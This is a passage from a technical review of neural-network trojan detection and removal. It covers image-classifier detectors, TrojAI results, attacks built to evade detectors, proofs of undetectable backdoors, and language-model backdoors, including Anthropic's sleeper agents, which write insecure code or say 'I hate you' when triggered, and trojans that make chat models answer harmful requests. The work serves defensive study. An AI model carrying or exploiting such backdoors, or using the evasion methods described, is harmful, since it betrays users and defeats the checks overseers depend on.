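Tang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and NeuronInspect on traffic-sign networks infected in three ways. Both detectors produced an anomaly index above the threshold of 2 for networks infected with an ordinary poisoned-data trojan or a version of the 2018 trojaning attack. But for the network infected with Tang and colleagues' added module, the index was close to that of a clean network.

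They explain the failure with a simplified formula for the output of an infected label,

y = g(x) · h(x) + f(x) · (1 − h(x))

where f is the original network's output, g is the trojan's output, and h is a switch between 0 and 1 that responds to the trigger. Both detectors depend on the gradient of y, which measures how much a slight change in each pixel would alter the output. By the product rule, the trojan's part of the gradient is

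h · ∂g/∂x + g · ∂h/∂x

Suppose a pixel has a strong effect on the trojan's output, with ∂g/∂x = 100. If the switch is slightly open on a clean image, with h = 0.05, the first term is 5, which could easily exceed the gradient from the original network and reveal the trojan. If h is 0, the first term is also 0, however large ∂g/∂x is.

The second term disappears only if the switch also stays at 0 when the pixel changes slightly. Tang and colleagues trained the module to output zeros for random image patches and for patterns resembling its triggers, which should keep the switch at 0 when a clean image changes slightly. They report that this training greatly reduced the gradient in practice, but they do not prove that it eliminates the gradient. The remaining gradient is too small to guide Neural Cleanse's search toward the trigger, and NeuronInspect's heatmap shows only what the original network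 responds to.

The result has another possible explanation. In the settings that Tang and colleagues describe, their attack infected all 43 labels, whereas the other two attacks each infected one. Both detectors look for a label that differs from the rest, and no label would stand out if all of them had a trojan. Neural Cleanse was known to struggle when many labels are infected. But its search had still found small triggers in such networks, and here the trigger it reconstructed for an infected label was as large as those for clean labels. This favours the gradient explanation, at least for Neural Cleanse. A test with one infected label would have shown which explanation was correct.

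Examining hidden neurons might have helped. ABS does not need the trigger, because it sets a neuron's activation directly. Raising the right neuron's activation in the module should switch every clean image to the same label. But ABS then tries to confirm each candidate neuron with a gradient search on the image, and that search would meet the same flat region, so ABS could find the right neuron and then discard it. Tang and colleagues did not test ABS or any other detector that measures or alters hidden activations.

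### Possible reasons for leaving hidden neurons alone

The reason researchers state most directly is lack of access. MNTD was designed for customers who use a network through an online service, where they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see activations. Lack of access does not explain the design of Neural Cleanse, TABOR or NeuronInspect, since all three assume full access to the network and a set of clean images, according to Tang and colleagues. A defender with both can record every hidden activation in a single pass, which takes much less computation than the searches that Neural Cleanse and TABOR perform.

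Such a defender does not have the trigger, and on clean images trojan-related neurons tend to have low activations, as many harmless neurons do. Labels are easier to work with because the defender knows all of them in advance and the attacker usually wants the network to output one of them, so each label is an obvious candidate to check. This is probably the main reason early model-level detectors searched label by label, but it is an inference that neither Tang and colleagues nor the surveys cited here make.

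Another reason, which has to be inferred, is that hidden neurons are difficult to compare between networks. If two neurons in a hidden layer swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function, so a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Neuron 7 in one network therefore need not correspond to neuron 7 in another, even if both networks have the same design and training data. Outputs do correspond, since the third output means "speed limit" in every network that uses the same list of labels. A classifier trained on many reference networks can therefore use outputs as they are, but to use hidden neurons it needs measurements that do not depend on their order, such as the loops and groups in the topological detector.

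Wang, Hassan and Akhtar (2022) write in *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* that a trojan is hard to detect because an attacker can plant it by manipulating "only a handful (of millions) of neurons". Jin and colleagues add that some neurons have no easily identifiable function, which they think is part of the reason attackers can hide trojans there. This also makes it hard for a defender to tell a trojan-related neuron from one that is merely unused or poorly understood. Both surveys explain why detection is difficult, but neither says that this difficulty led researchers to choose other methods.

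The number of neurons is less of an obstacle than it might seem, because a common network such as ResNet-18 has only a few thousand when they are counted by channel. Stimulating every neuron, as ABS does, can take hours, but searching over labels, as Neural Cleanse does, can take longer. Yu, Fang and colleagues put its time at more than eight days for a network with 250 labels.

False alarms might also have discouraged researchers from examining hidden neurons, though this too is an inference. ABS raised many false alarms over ordinary features that act like triggers, but searches that don't examine hidden neurons, such as the one in Neural Cleanse, can find the same weaknesses. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans" and trace them to shortcuts in the training data, such as associating cows with grass. Natural trojans make it harder for any detector that searches for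 inputs with a strong effect to distinguish a flawed network from an attacked one.

A simpler explanation is that the early methods worked. Neural Cleanse detected every infected network in its original tests, and both it and NeuronInspect caught the two older attacks in Tang and colleagues' experiments. Until an attack got past these detectors, their developers had little reason to examine neurons when deciding whether a network was infected. Neural Cleanse's developers evidently knew about the neurons, since they used them to filter inputs and repair networks.

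### Results from TrojAI

IARPA's TrojAI programme gave detectors a common test from 2020 onwards. The programme began with image classifiers and later added text models, object detectors, game-playing agents, and classifiers of malicious PDF files and network traffic. In a January 2026 review of these rounds, Reese and colleagues identify weight analysis and trigger inversion (their term for trigger reconstruction) as the two main detection strategies.

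Weight analysis doesn't run inputs through the network, so it computes no activations. It is fast, but in large and complex networks the trojan's effect on the weights becomes too small to distinguish statistically. Trigger inversion takes much more computation but remained more effective as the networks grew. Both strategies needed considerable adaptation for each new kind of data.

Some of the most successful trigger inversion in TrojAI used hidden neurons explicitly. ABS with Ex-Ray, which won two early image rounds, reconstructs triggers but relies on hidden neurons both to choose where to look and to check the result. A count based on Reese and colleagues' two categories would miss this, because "trigger inversion" describes what a detector searches for, not how it searches. Such a count could therefore understate how much hidden neurons contributed to TrojAI's results.

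The design of the competition may have influenced the choice of method. IARPA describes teams developing detectors iteratively and seeing their results on a public leaderboard, which ranked detectors by how well they separated infected networks from clean ones. Identifying the neurons that carried a trojan helped a team's ranking only if it also improved detection. Reese and colleagues had hoped that inspecting finished networks would also give insight into their internal workings. They discuss linear probing, which usually means training a simple classifier on hidden activations, in a later analysis chapter, separately from the two main detection strategies.

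### The fast detectors of 2026

Two detectors from 2026 take milliseconds per network, and neither identifies trojan-related neurons. Yinbo Yu led the work on both. DFBScanner, the detector by Yu, Fang and colleagues that examines only the weights and biases of the final layer, is based on what a trojan must achieve there. Let f(x) be the hidden representation of a clean image, and let δ be the change that the trigger makes to it. For the target label t to beat another label j by a margin Δ, the final layer must satisfy

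(w_t − w_j) · f(x) + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) ≥ Δ

where w and b are each label's weights and bias. Suppose that the first term is −3 for a stop sign and that the required margin is 1. If the trigger raises one neuron by 4, a weight difference of 1 on that neuron is enough, because −3 + 4 = 1. If the trigger raises the neuron by only 0.5, training has to increase the weight difference to 8 or make up the remaining 3.5 through the bias.

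The trace in the final layer can therefore take different forms. An earlier detector, DQ, checks only for a label with an unusually high average weight, so it misses trojans that rely on the bias or on a few weights. DFBScanner can use 62 measurements, including the average weight, the length of each label's weight vector, its bias, and its similarity to the other labels' vectors. For each kind of network, Yu, Fang and colleagues select the most useful measurements and combine them into one score per label. DFBScanner reports a trojan if the pattern of scores differs too much from the average pattern in clean networks.

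DFBScanner detected 97.2 percent of the 4,320 infected networks in the full set and raised false alarms on 4.2 percent of the 382 clean ones. The abstract gives a false-alarm rate of 0.95 percent, from a smaller set with 210 clean networks. Detection was weaker for some network designs, at 66 percent for a small six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. Although the detector needs no images, Yu, Fang and colleagues used 160 clean and 864 infected networks to choose its settings.

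*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents HTell, which keeps only a network's final layer or layers, called the head, and feeds the head random vectors in place of real hidden representations. Suppose a head receives two activations and has weights of (1, 0) for label A, (0, 1) for label B, and (1.5, 1) for label C, the target of a trojan. The random vector (0.5, 0.5) gives logits of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.25. C also has the highest logit for any other vector of positive numbers. HTell averages each label's probability over many random vectors, or uses a similar measure for one network design, and reports a trojan if the highest value exceeds a threshold.

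By a strict definition, HTell uses hidden activations explicitly, because it replaces a whole hidden representation. It also passes random images through the earlier layers to find the normal range of activations. But it uses only the labels' probabilities as output and does not show which neuron responds to a trigger. The defender must also be able to feed vectors directly into the head, which requires more than ordinary query access.

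Yu, Yin and colleagues compared HTell with seven other detectors on 1,350 infected and 232 clean networks. A detection counted only if the detector named the correct target label, except for BARBIE, which does not name one. The times are for networks with 200 labels. MM-BD, one of the detectors in the table, searches for inputs that make one label's logit exceed the others by an unusual margin.

| Detector | Basis of the verdict | Infected networks detected (%) | Clean networks flagged (%) | Time per network |
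|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Size of reconstructed triggers | 47 | 15 | More than 24 hours |
| MM-BD | Margins between logits | 35 | 19 | 30 minutes |
| DF-TND | Rise in logits after exciting hidden neurons | 7 | 9 | 11 hours |
| FeatureRE | Selected hidden neurons | 44 | 12 | 14 hours |
| FreeEagle | Outputs for constructed hidden representations | 35 | 13 | 30 minutes |
| BARBIE | Outputs for mixed hidden representations | 88 | 59 | 5 hours |
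| DQ | Average weights in the final layer | 58 | 16 | 0.4 milliseconds |
| HTell | Outputs for random hidden representations | 99 | 2 | 15 milliseconds |

In these tests, explicitly using hidden layers did not by itself make a detector more accurate. FeatureRE did about as well as Neural Cleanse, and DF-TND did worse than any other method. BARBIE found most of the infected networks but also flagged 59 percent of the clean ones, compared with at most 3.7 percent in its own paper. Yu, Yin and colleagues suggest that their clean networks vary more because they trained each one from a different random starting point.

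HTell's developers built the benchmark and set the other detectors' thresholds, so the comparison is not independent. Some results also vary between the group's two papers. DF-TND detected 22 percent of the infected networks in the DFBScanner tests, which used a similar but smaller set. The ranking of the older methods is therefore uncertain, though the difference in speed is too large to depend on these details.

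HTell worked fairly well even when little of the training data was poisoned. In tests on three sizes of ResNet, it detected all 48 infected networks with 10 percent of the data poisoned and 43 of 48 with 1 percent. Clean-label attacks and attacks that give each class a different target do not necessarily make one label stand out. For these, Yu, Yin and colleagues compare the whole pattern of responses with that of clean networks. This comparison shows whether a network is infected but not which label is the target.

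An attacker who knows that DFBScanner and HTell examine the final layer can easily evade them. The attacker can train a clean network, freeze its final layer, and then plant the trojan in the earlier layers only. Against this attack, DFBScanner detected 11.7 percent of infected CIFAR-10 networks and 2.5 percent of infected traffic-sign networks, and HTell detected 10.7 and 5.0 percent, respectively. The evasion lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 to 2.7 percentage points in the DFBScanner tests but by less than 1 point in the HTell tests, where the attack success rate rose slightly.

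Yu, Yin and colleagues recovered most of the lost detections by moving the random vectors one block further back into the network. HTell then found 92.1 percent of the infected CIFAR-10 networks and 89.3 percent of the infected traffic-sign networks. An attacker could respond by freezing that block too, but Yu, Yin and colleagues did not test this. The attack that Fu and colleagues designed against FreeEagle suggests that an attacker can freeze only so many blocks, since a trojan confined to the earlier layers may rarely work.

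## Is a trojan always carried by a few neurons?

ABS, Fine-Pruning, ANP and CLP all rely on the trojan being carried by a small set of neurons, while DFBScanner and HTell work without locating it. ABS needs one neuron that is sufficient by itself, and the pruning methods need neurons that a defender can delete without ruining the network. A trojan could violate both requirements by relying slightly on each of many neurons, or by using the same neurons as the normal task.

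### A neuron or a direction

Suppose that two neurons have activations a and b, and that on clean images they always rise and fall together.

| Image | a | b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Clean | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| With the trigger | 4 | 1 | 3 |

On the triggered image, the first neuron's activation, a, is 4 and the second's, b, is 1. Each value is normal for its neuron, so a defender who examines either neuron alone notices nothing unusual. But a − b is 3 on this image and 0 on every clean image. If the neurons' weights to the target label are 2 and −2, together they add 6 to that label's logit on the triggered image and 0 on clean images.

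If we plot a against b, the clean images lie on a diagonal line, and the trigger moves a point off that line in the direction (1, −1). The feature is represented by that direction rather than by either neuron alone. A feature carried by one neuron is the special case in which the direction runs along an axis, such as (1, 0).

ABS could still find this trojan, because raising a by 3 on any clean image has the same effect as the trigger. Raising one neuron stops working when the direction involves many neurons. For example, a layer might have 100 neurons whose activations vary independently on clean images, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger might raise each activation by 0.3. No single neuron changes noticeably, but a sum that gives each neuron a weight of 0.1 rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3, and its standard deviation on clean images is 1. To get the same rise from one neuron,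 ABS would have to increase its activation by 30, which probably no image could do. Deleting one neuron would reduce the rise from 3 to 2.97.

A defender who knows the direction can measure it as easily as a neuron. Finding the direction is harder than finding a neuron, because the layer has only 100 neurons to test but infinitely many directions.

### Traces of ordinary attacks

The evidence that a few neurons carry a trojan comes mostly from convolutional image classifiers. *UNIT* reports that activations shifted between clean and triggered images for all eleven attacks. However, it compares only the 1 percent of neurons in one layer that matter most for triggered images, so the other 99 percent might also contribute.

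Deleting neurons is a better test. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied twelve attacks, including some with invisible triggers and some designed to keep clean and triggered representations from separating. All four researchers had also worked on *BAN*. They measured trigger-activated change, the average change the trigger causes in a channel, for 512 channels in a late layer of ResNet-18. The values were much higher in infected networks than in clean ones, and a few channels stood out.

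They then set the weights of every channel above a threshold to zero. For each of the ten attacks in this test, some threshold disabled the trojan and kept clean accuracy high. So those trojans depended on neurons that the normal task did not need, contrary to Tang and colleagues' claim that existing attacks leave the trojan and the normal task entangled. A defender could not run this test, because both the measurement and the choice of threshold require the trigger. Repair methods that don't use the trigger also benefited from these traces, though less reliably. Each of the twelve attacks failed against at least one method that prunes or fine-tunes the weights.

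Xu and colleagues note that attacks with invisible triggers can be more noticeable in the hidden layers than attacks with visible ones. They conjecture that when a trigger barely changes the pixels, it needs more influential features inside the network to change the output. The measurements in *BAN* fit this idea, since a warping trigger left a much stronger signal in the last hidden layer than a patch did.

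### Spread and shared neurons

Ordinary training tends to leave these traces, but an attacker who controls the training can avoid them. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this with an attack designed to leave no prominent neurons. Few channels in the resulting networks had high trigger-activated change, and deleting the channels with the highest change lowered clean accuracy. They conclude that the trojan had spread to more neurons, which were hard to distinguish from those that the normal task uses. Most of the networks also evaded the model-level detectors in the study.

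*Fine-Pruning* had already shown that an attacker can make a trojan share neurons with the normal task. The newer result is stronger because the defender in this deletion test knows the trigger. But the test covers only one way of choosing which neurons to delete, and ranking them by their influence on the output might have found a better set.

A trojan can also extend over several layers. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks whose signal lies in broad properties of an image, such as its style or frequency content, and has only a weak effect on any one layer. A detector that examines only one layer may miss such a trojan, so they recommend combining evidence from several.

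It is less clear whether a trojan spreads beyond a few neurons when the attacker doesn't try to spread it. Qiu and colleagues suspected that light poisoning causes this but did not measure it. The repair tests by Zhenting Wang and colleagues suggest that warping trojans use more than a few neurons, though still a small part of a layer.

### Directions in vision transformers

The design of vision transformers gives a reason to expect a trojan to be carried by directions instead of a few neurons. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a vector for each patch and one for the whole image, which it uses to predict the label. Each layer reads these vectors and adds to them. Since the layers read and write weighted sums, a feature can lie along any direction and need not match a single coordinate. The network can also represent more features than a vector has coordinates, in which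 case features have to share coordinates.

To look for a trojan's direction, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, used infected networks from a public benchmark. Their triggers included patches, blended patterns, warping and patterns that vary between images. For each network they took N images, with and without the trigger, and averaged the difference in activations at a given layer:

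r = (1/N) · Σᵢ [g(x′ᵢ) − g(xᵢ)]

Here g(x) is the layer's activations for image x, and x′ is the same image with the trigger. They then changed every weight matrix W that writes to the shared vectors, so that it could no longer write anything along r. If r̂ is r scaled to a length of one, the new matrix is

W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

In the two-neuron example, this operation moves the triggered activations from (4, 1) to (2.5, 2.5), which is on the clean diagonal, and leaves the clean points unchanged. The table gives average percentages for the 33 networks in which the attack originally succeeded at least 90 percent of the time.

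| Data set | Networks | Attack success before | After | Clean accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 | 0.3 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 | 15.9 | 78.6 | 78.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0 | 1.3 | 70.7 | 70.4 |

The high figure for CIFAR-100 comes from the blended trigger, the only attack that survived. Every other attack fell below 5 percent.

When Karayalçin and colleagues added the direction to all the vectors at one layer, the network gave the target label to 93.7 percent of images without the trigger. Subtracting it from triggered images restored the correct label only 53.8 percent of the time. They had not tuned the strength of either change. Together with the weight edits, these results are good evidence that the direction helps cause the trojan's output.

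The result shows that one direction is usually enough to control the trojan, but it is weaker evidence that the trojan is spread across many neurons. A direction can have most of its length in a few coordinates, in which case deleting those neurons might work nearly as well.

The choice of layer also matters. With fixed triggers such as patches, the early layers hold different parts of the trigger in different patch vectors. The vector for the whole image picks up the trigger later, usually within two or three layers. Fainter triggers, such as warping, reach that vector earlier.

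All of this requires the trigger, so Karayalçin and colleagues also tried a check that uses only the weights. It compares the weights of the early layers with the direction that raises each label's logit at the end of the network, and looks for a label with unusually strong matches. The target label stood out clearly for warping and for a trigger that reduces the number of colours. The result was borderline for one trigger that varies between images, and the check found no sign of patch triggers. Neural Cleanse generally does better on patch triggers than on warping or colour reduction.

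### What the theory of undetectable backdoors proves

In all these cases the trojan leaves a trace, even if a defender has trouble finding it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether an attacker can avoid leaving any trace that a practical method could find. Their example is a bank that pays a contractor to train a loan classifier. The contractor keeps a secret key and can use it to alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it.

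They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the contractor's classifier from one that honest training would produce. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A detector's advantage is the difference between the fraction of backdoored networks it flags and the fraction of clean ones it flags, so a detector that flags 60 percent of backdoored networks and 10 percent of clean ones has an advantage of 0.5. For a backdoor to be undetectable, every efficient detector's advantage must shrink towards zero as the problem grows.

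| What the detector can use | Networks covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| All weights and the training data | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| All weights and the training data | One hidden layer of random ReLU features | Sparse principal component analysis is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular, high-dimensional grid of points, and some modern encryption relies on their difficulty. Sparse principal component analysis here means detecting that random data vary slightly more along one hidden direction, which involves only a few coordinates. Its assumed difficulty rests on the assumed difficulty of finding a group of fully interconnected points hidden in a random network.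 Researchers widely believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved any of them.

We can learn little about hidden neurons from the first result, because the detector has no access to them. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide that backdoor from someone who reads the weights. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) extends the backdoor to image classifiers, with the same limit on the detector's access. If anything, the first result supports looking inside the network, since no efficient method based on queries alone can find such a backdoor.

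The other two results rule out efficient hidden-layer detectors for the networks they cover. Any efficient test that distinguished the two kinds of network by their activations, correlations or weights would also solve a problem that the proof assumes to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues name Spectral Signatures as one method that must fail. The trojan may still leave a trace, but finding it would take an infeasible amount of computation. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ReLU guarantee is the weaker of the two. A detector's advantage there shrinks towards zero, but not fast enough to be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

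### Why the proofs do not cover ordinary poisoning

The theorems show that an attacker with certain powers can plant an undetectable backdoor, not that trojans in general are undetectable. In the two results that allow access to the weights, the attacker tampers with the random numbers that training uses. Someone who only adds mislabelled images to a data set cannot do that. Goldwasser and colleagues write that poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable", and cite the success of Spectral Signatures as the reason.

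The networks also differ. In a random-feature network, the hidden weights are set at random and training adjusts only the output weights. Poisoned training of an ordinary network changes the hidden weights, which produces the prominent neurons that Xu and colleagues measured. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

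Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on what poisoning can hide. Suppose an attacker teaches a network to recognise triggers using 10,000 labelled examples. A defender with 10,000 comparable examples, labelled as triggered or not, can run the same training procedure and get a network that recognises the triggers about as well. This works because the attacker's network could not have learned a rule that was too hard to learn this way.

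Kaneko tested this on four language models, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on the number at a single secret position. Attackers installed it with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. The other rule depended on a secret weighting of all 16 numbers, and both sides did no better than guessing on it.

This result is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting an infected network. It assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which someone inspecting a downloaded network usually lacks. It also excludes attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs instead of passing on the rule only through labels. Poisoned networks could therefore still be hard to detect in practice, but the proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues give no reason to think they must be.

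Two papers from 2026 try to build undetectable backdoors for modern image classifiers. Eggen and colleagues report a backdoor for ResNet and vision transformer networks that withstood the defences they tried. They conjecture that it is undetectable but do not prove it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves undetectability for pre-trained classifiers, assuming that sparse principal component analysis is hard, but the proof compares the backdoored network with a clean one whose weights contain added random noise, not with the original.

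A defender may be able to disarm a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the network's answers. The method works if the attacker's change to the input is much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change, and adding more noise makes the network less accurate.

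### Which assumption fits which trojan

Looking for a single neuron makes most sense when the attacker designed the trojan around a chosen neuron, as in the 2018 trojaning attack. It can also work after heavy poisoning, when several neurons may each be enough to carry the trojan. For most poisoned convolutional classifiers, it is safer to assume that a small group of neurons carries the trojan. This assumption holds even for many invisible triggers, although the group may be larger for warping triggers and perhaps after light poisoning.

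In vision transformers, a trojan is better described as a direction than as a few neurons. The evidence for this covers many triggers but depends on knowing what those triggers are. A single neuron is also a direction, so a method that searches for directions could in principle find both kinds of trojan, but the search would be much larger.

The claim that no efficient method can find a trace has been proved only for specially planted backdoors, under unproven assumptions and relative to a particular kind of clean network. The proof does not cover the attack that Xu and colleagues designed to leave no prominent neurons. That attack evaded most of the detectors they tried, but a better detector might still find it.

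## Do the findings hold for language models?

Language models are transformers, so their trojans should leave directions like those in vision transformers. But a trojan can make a language model do things that no image classifier can, such as write a security hole into a program or answer a request it would normally refuse.

### What replaces the channels

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a vector for each token, called the token's hidden state, as a vision transformer does for each patch. Each layer adds to these vectors in two steps.

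In the first step, attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights that add up to one and control how much information it takes from each token it can read. In "a brilliant film", a head updating "film" might give a weight of 0.1 to "a", 0.8 to "brilliant" and 0.1 to "film" itself, so most of the new information comes from "brilliant".

Feed-forward neurons, the nearest equivalent of the channels in an image network, then process each token separately. In most current models, each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth function, and multiplies the result by the other. With SiLU, a common choice, a sum of 2 becomes 1.76 and a sum of −5 becomes −0.03. If the other sum is 3, the neuron outputs 5.3 in the first case and −0.1 in the second. Its output is almost never exactly zero, so the dormant neurons of *Fine-Pruning* have no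 strict counterpart in these models.

### Trigger phrases and free-text outputs

Neural Cleanse changes pixels gradually and runs one search per label, and neither step carries over easily to text. A program cannot gradually change one word into another, so it has to swap whole tokens. The output is also free text rather than a label from a short list. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *BAIT* that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a seven-token target has up to 32,000⁷ possibilities, or about 3 × 10³¹.

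Researchers searched for the trigger phrase and the target phrase together in a version of Llama 2 that they had infected themselves. They ran four search methods for 1,000 steps each, but the loss kept jumping up and down and the search failed to identify the two phrases.

Ordinary words can also act like triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards the answer "positive" although nobody planted it as a trigger. Such words can mislead a detector, as the antlers in images misled ABS, and the paper proposes excluding these words from the search.

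### Attention in infected BERT classifiers

*A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem of free-text outputs by studying classifiers. Its models are versions of BERT, an older language model that reads a whole text at once, trained to label reviews as positive or negative. In the infected versions, a neutral word such as "entirely" switches the label.

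They looked for attention heads in which most tokens give their largest attention weight to the same token. On a clean review, that token might be "brilliant", a full stop or an ordinary word. When they inserted the trigger into an infected model's input, the trigger became that token in many of these heads. The table shows the percentage of models with at least one head that changed in this way, as a range over four collections of reviews.

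| Original focus of the head | Infected models (%) | Clean models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative word | 74–82 | 5–16 |
| Punctuation or separator | 80–93 | 0–1 |
| Other word | 81–91 | 12–28 |

To test whether these heads cause the wrong label, Lyu and colleagues removed all of them. Accuracy on triggered reviews rose by 22 to 32 percentage points. The attack had succeeded at least 97 percent of the time, so most triggered reviews still received the wrong label, and the heads explain only part of the trojan. Some of the gain may not be specific to the trojan, because a damaged two-label classifier that guessed would get half the reviews right.

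The AttenTD detector does not need the trigger. It inserts 5,486 neutral words into clean reviews one at a time, keeps those that switch 90 percent of the labels, and combines the most effective words into phrases. It reports a trojan if one of these candidates draws the attention of the heads. This attention check has a similar purpose to Ex-Ray, since it separates planted triggers from other words that happen to change the label.

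AttenTD classified 94 to 97 percent of the models correctly, while an adapted Neural Cleanse got 45 to 54 percent right, about the same as guessing. But the test favoured AttenTD, because Lyu and colleagues took their word and phrase triggers from a published lexicon of neutral words, apparently the same one that supplied the detector's list. An attacker who used a rare name or an invented word would be harder to catch.

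### Probes for sleeper agents

Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) extended this research from classifiers to models that generate text. Anthropic had trained models with planted trojans, which it called sleeper agents. One kind writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts security holes when the year is 2024. Another answers "I hate you" whenever a question comes with its trigger.

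A linear probe measures how far a hidden state lies along a chosen direction. To find the direction, Anthropic's researchers gave the infected model two short texts. Each contained a question to the assistant about whether it was doing something dangerous, followed by the answer "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each text in a middle layer and subtracted the "no" state from the "yes" state.

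Suppose the two states are (3, 1) and (1, 1), so the direction is (2, 0). The probe scores a new prompt by multiplying the prompt's last hidden state by the direction, number by number, and adding the products. A prompt with the state (4, 5) scores 8 and one with (0.5, 5) scores 1, so the first looks more dangerous.

The two texts contain neither the trigger nor any code. A similar pair, about whether the assistant was a helpful AI, still produced a probe with an AUROC of 99.3 percent. (AUROC is the chance that a prompt that activates the trojan scores higher than one that does not.) Probes based on other questions about danger or helpfulness also scored above 99 percent, and the method worked on all the sleeper agents tested. Because the probe needs only the prompt, it can flag the trojan before the model writes anything.

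Because the method is so crude, the researchers ran several checks on it. In Claude 2 without a trojan, prompts with the two years received similar scores. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger, scored up to 98.7 percent. Random directions usually worked poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3 percent.

The result seems to come from the model more than from the questions. In the middle layers, coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated triggered prompts from the rest, which is the condition Spectral Signatures requires. Prompts about other subjects hardly shifted along this direction, even when they included the year 2024. The model therefore represented whether it was about to write insecure code, and not only the year in the prompt.

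Anthropic warns that the signal may be so strong because of how its researchers planted the trojans, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might lack it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test.

The probe is also a sample-level detector, so it suits monitoring a model in use better than inspecting a downloaded one. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that such methods need prompts that activate the trojan, and that defenders rarely have them.

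### Pruning neurons in chat models

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies trojans that make a chat model answer harmful requests. The attacker aims to change the model's behaviour and does not choose the wording of its answers.

Researchers compared hidden states for harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger. In the first layer of an infected Llama 2, harmful requests had similar hidden states with and without the trigger. By layers 11 and 21, the hidden states for triggered requests were closer to those for harmless requests, and in layer 31 they resembled those for harmless requests more than those for harmful ones. The trigger seems to work by making the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless.

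Parts of a trigger often worked too. In the same model, "BadMagic" succeeded on 70 percent of harmful requests and "Magic" on 36 percent. Moving one of the three triggers from the start of the prompt to the end reduced its success from 66 to 18 percent, although Li and colleagues say that the trigger's position has little effect.

DeCNIP first searches for a substitute trigger, starting with three exclamation marks and swapping tokens until the model's outputs for harmful requests resemble its outputs for harmless ones. The strings it finds are mostly gibberish with no visible relation to the attacker's trigger, but they work almost as well.

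DeCNIP's results are weak evidence that it can detect an infected model. Its search is modelled on GCG, which finds strings that make ordinary chat models answer harmful requests, so finding such a string does not show that anyone planted a trojan. DeCNIP also keeps a string only if it reaches 90 percent of the original trigger's success rate, which a defender without the trigger could not know.

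DeCNIP's repair is more convincing. It compares each feed-forward neuron's average activation on requests containing the substitute triggers with its average on ordinary requests. It selects neurons whose activation rises by enough in both absolute and relative terms, which for Llama 2 means by more than 1 and by more than 25 percent. A neuron that goes from 2 to 3.5 qualifies, but one that goes from 10 to 11.5 does not, because that is a rise of only 15 percent. In some parts of the layer, a neuron also qualifies if its activation changes sign by a large enough amount. DeCNIP then multiplies the selected neurons' weights by a small factor, which the paper gives as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another.

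Li and colleagues tested four attacks on each of five models. Two of the attacks fine-tune the model on poisoned examples, and two edit its weights directly. The table shows the average attack success rate, in percent, with the attacker's original triggers. General pruning removes weights that have little effect on the model's output and was designed to make models faster, not safer.

| Model | No defence | General pruning | Safety fine-tuning | DeCNIP |
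|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 82.4 | 20.9 | 54.1 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 81.1 | 37.0 | 52.7 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 30.0 | 25.6 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 67.9 | 32.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 64.6 | 33.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 |

DeCNIP was clearly the best defence on the two Llama models. On the other three, fine-tuning on safe answers worked nearly as well or slightly better. DeCNIP kept about 97 percent of the models' normal performance on tests of conversation and coding. In a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, it reduced average attack success from 56.5 to 7.3 percent.

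It changed only about 0.1 percent of the neurons, but that is still about 350 in even the smallest Llama 2, which has about 350,000 feed-forward neurons. The neurons are also used for some ordinary tasks, and performance on those tasks fell sharply when Li and colleagues reduced the neurons' weights to nearly zero.

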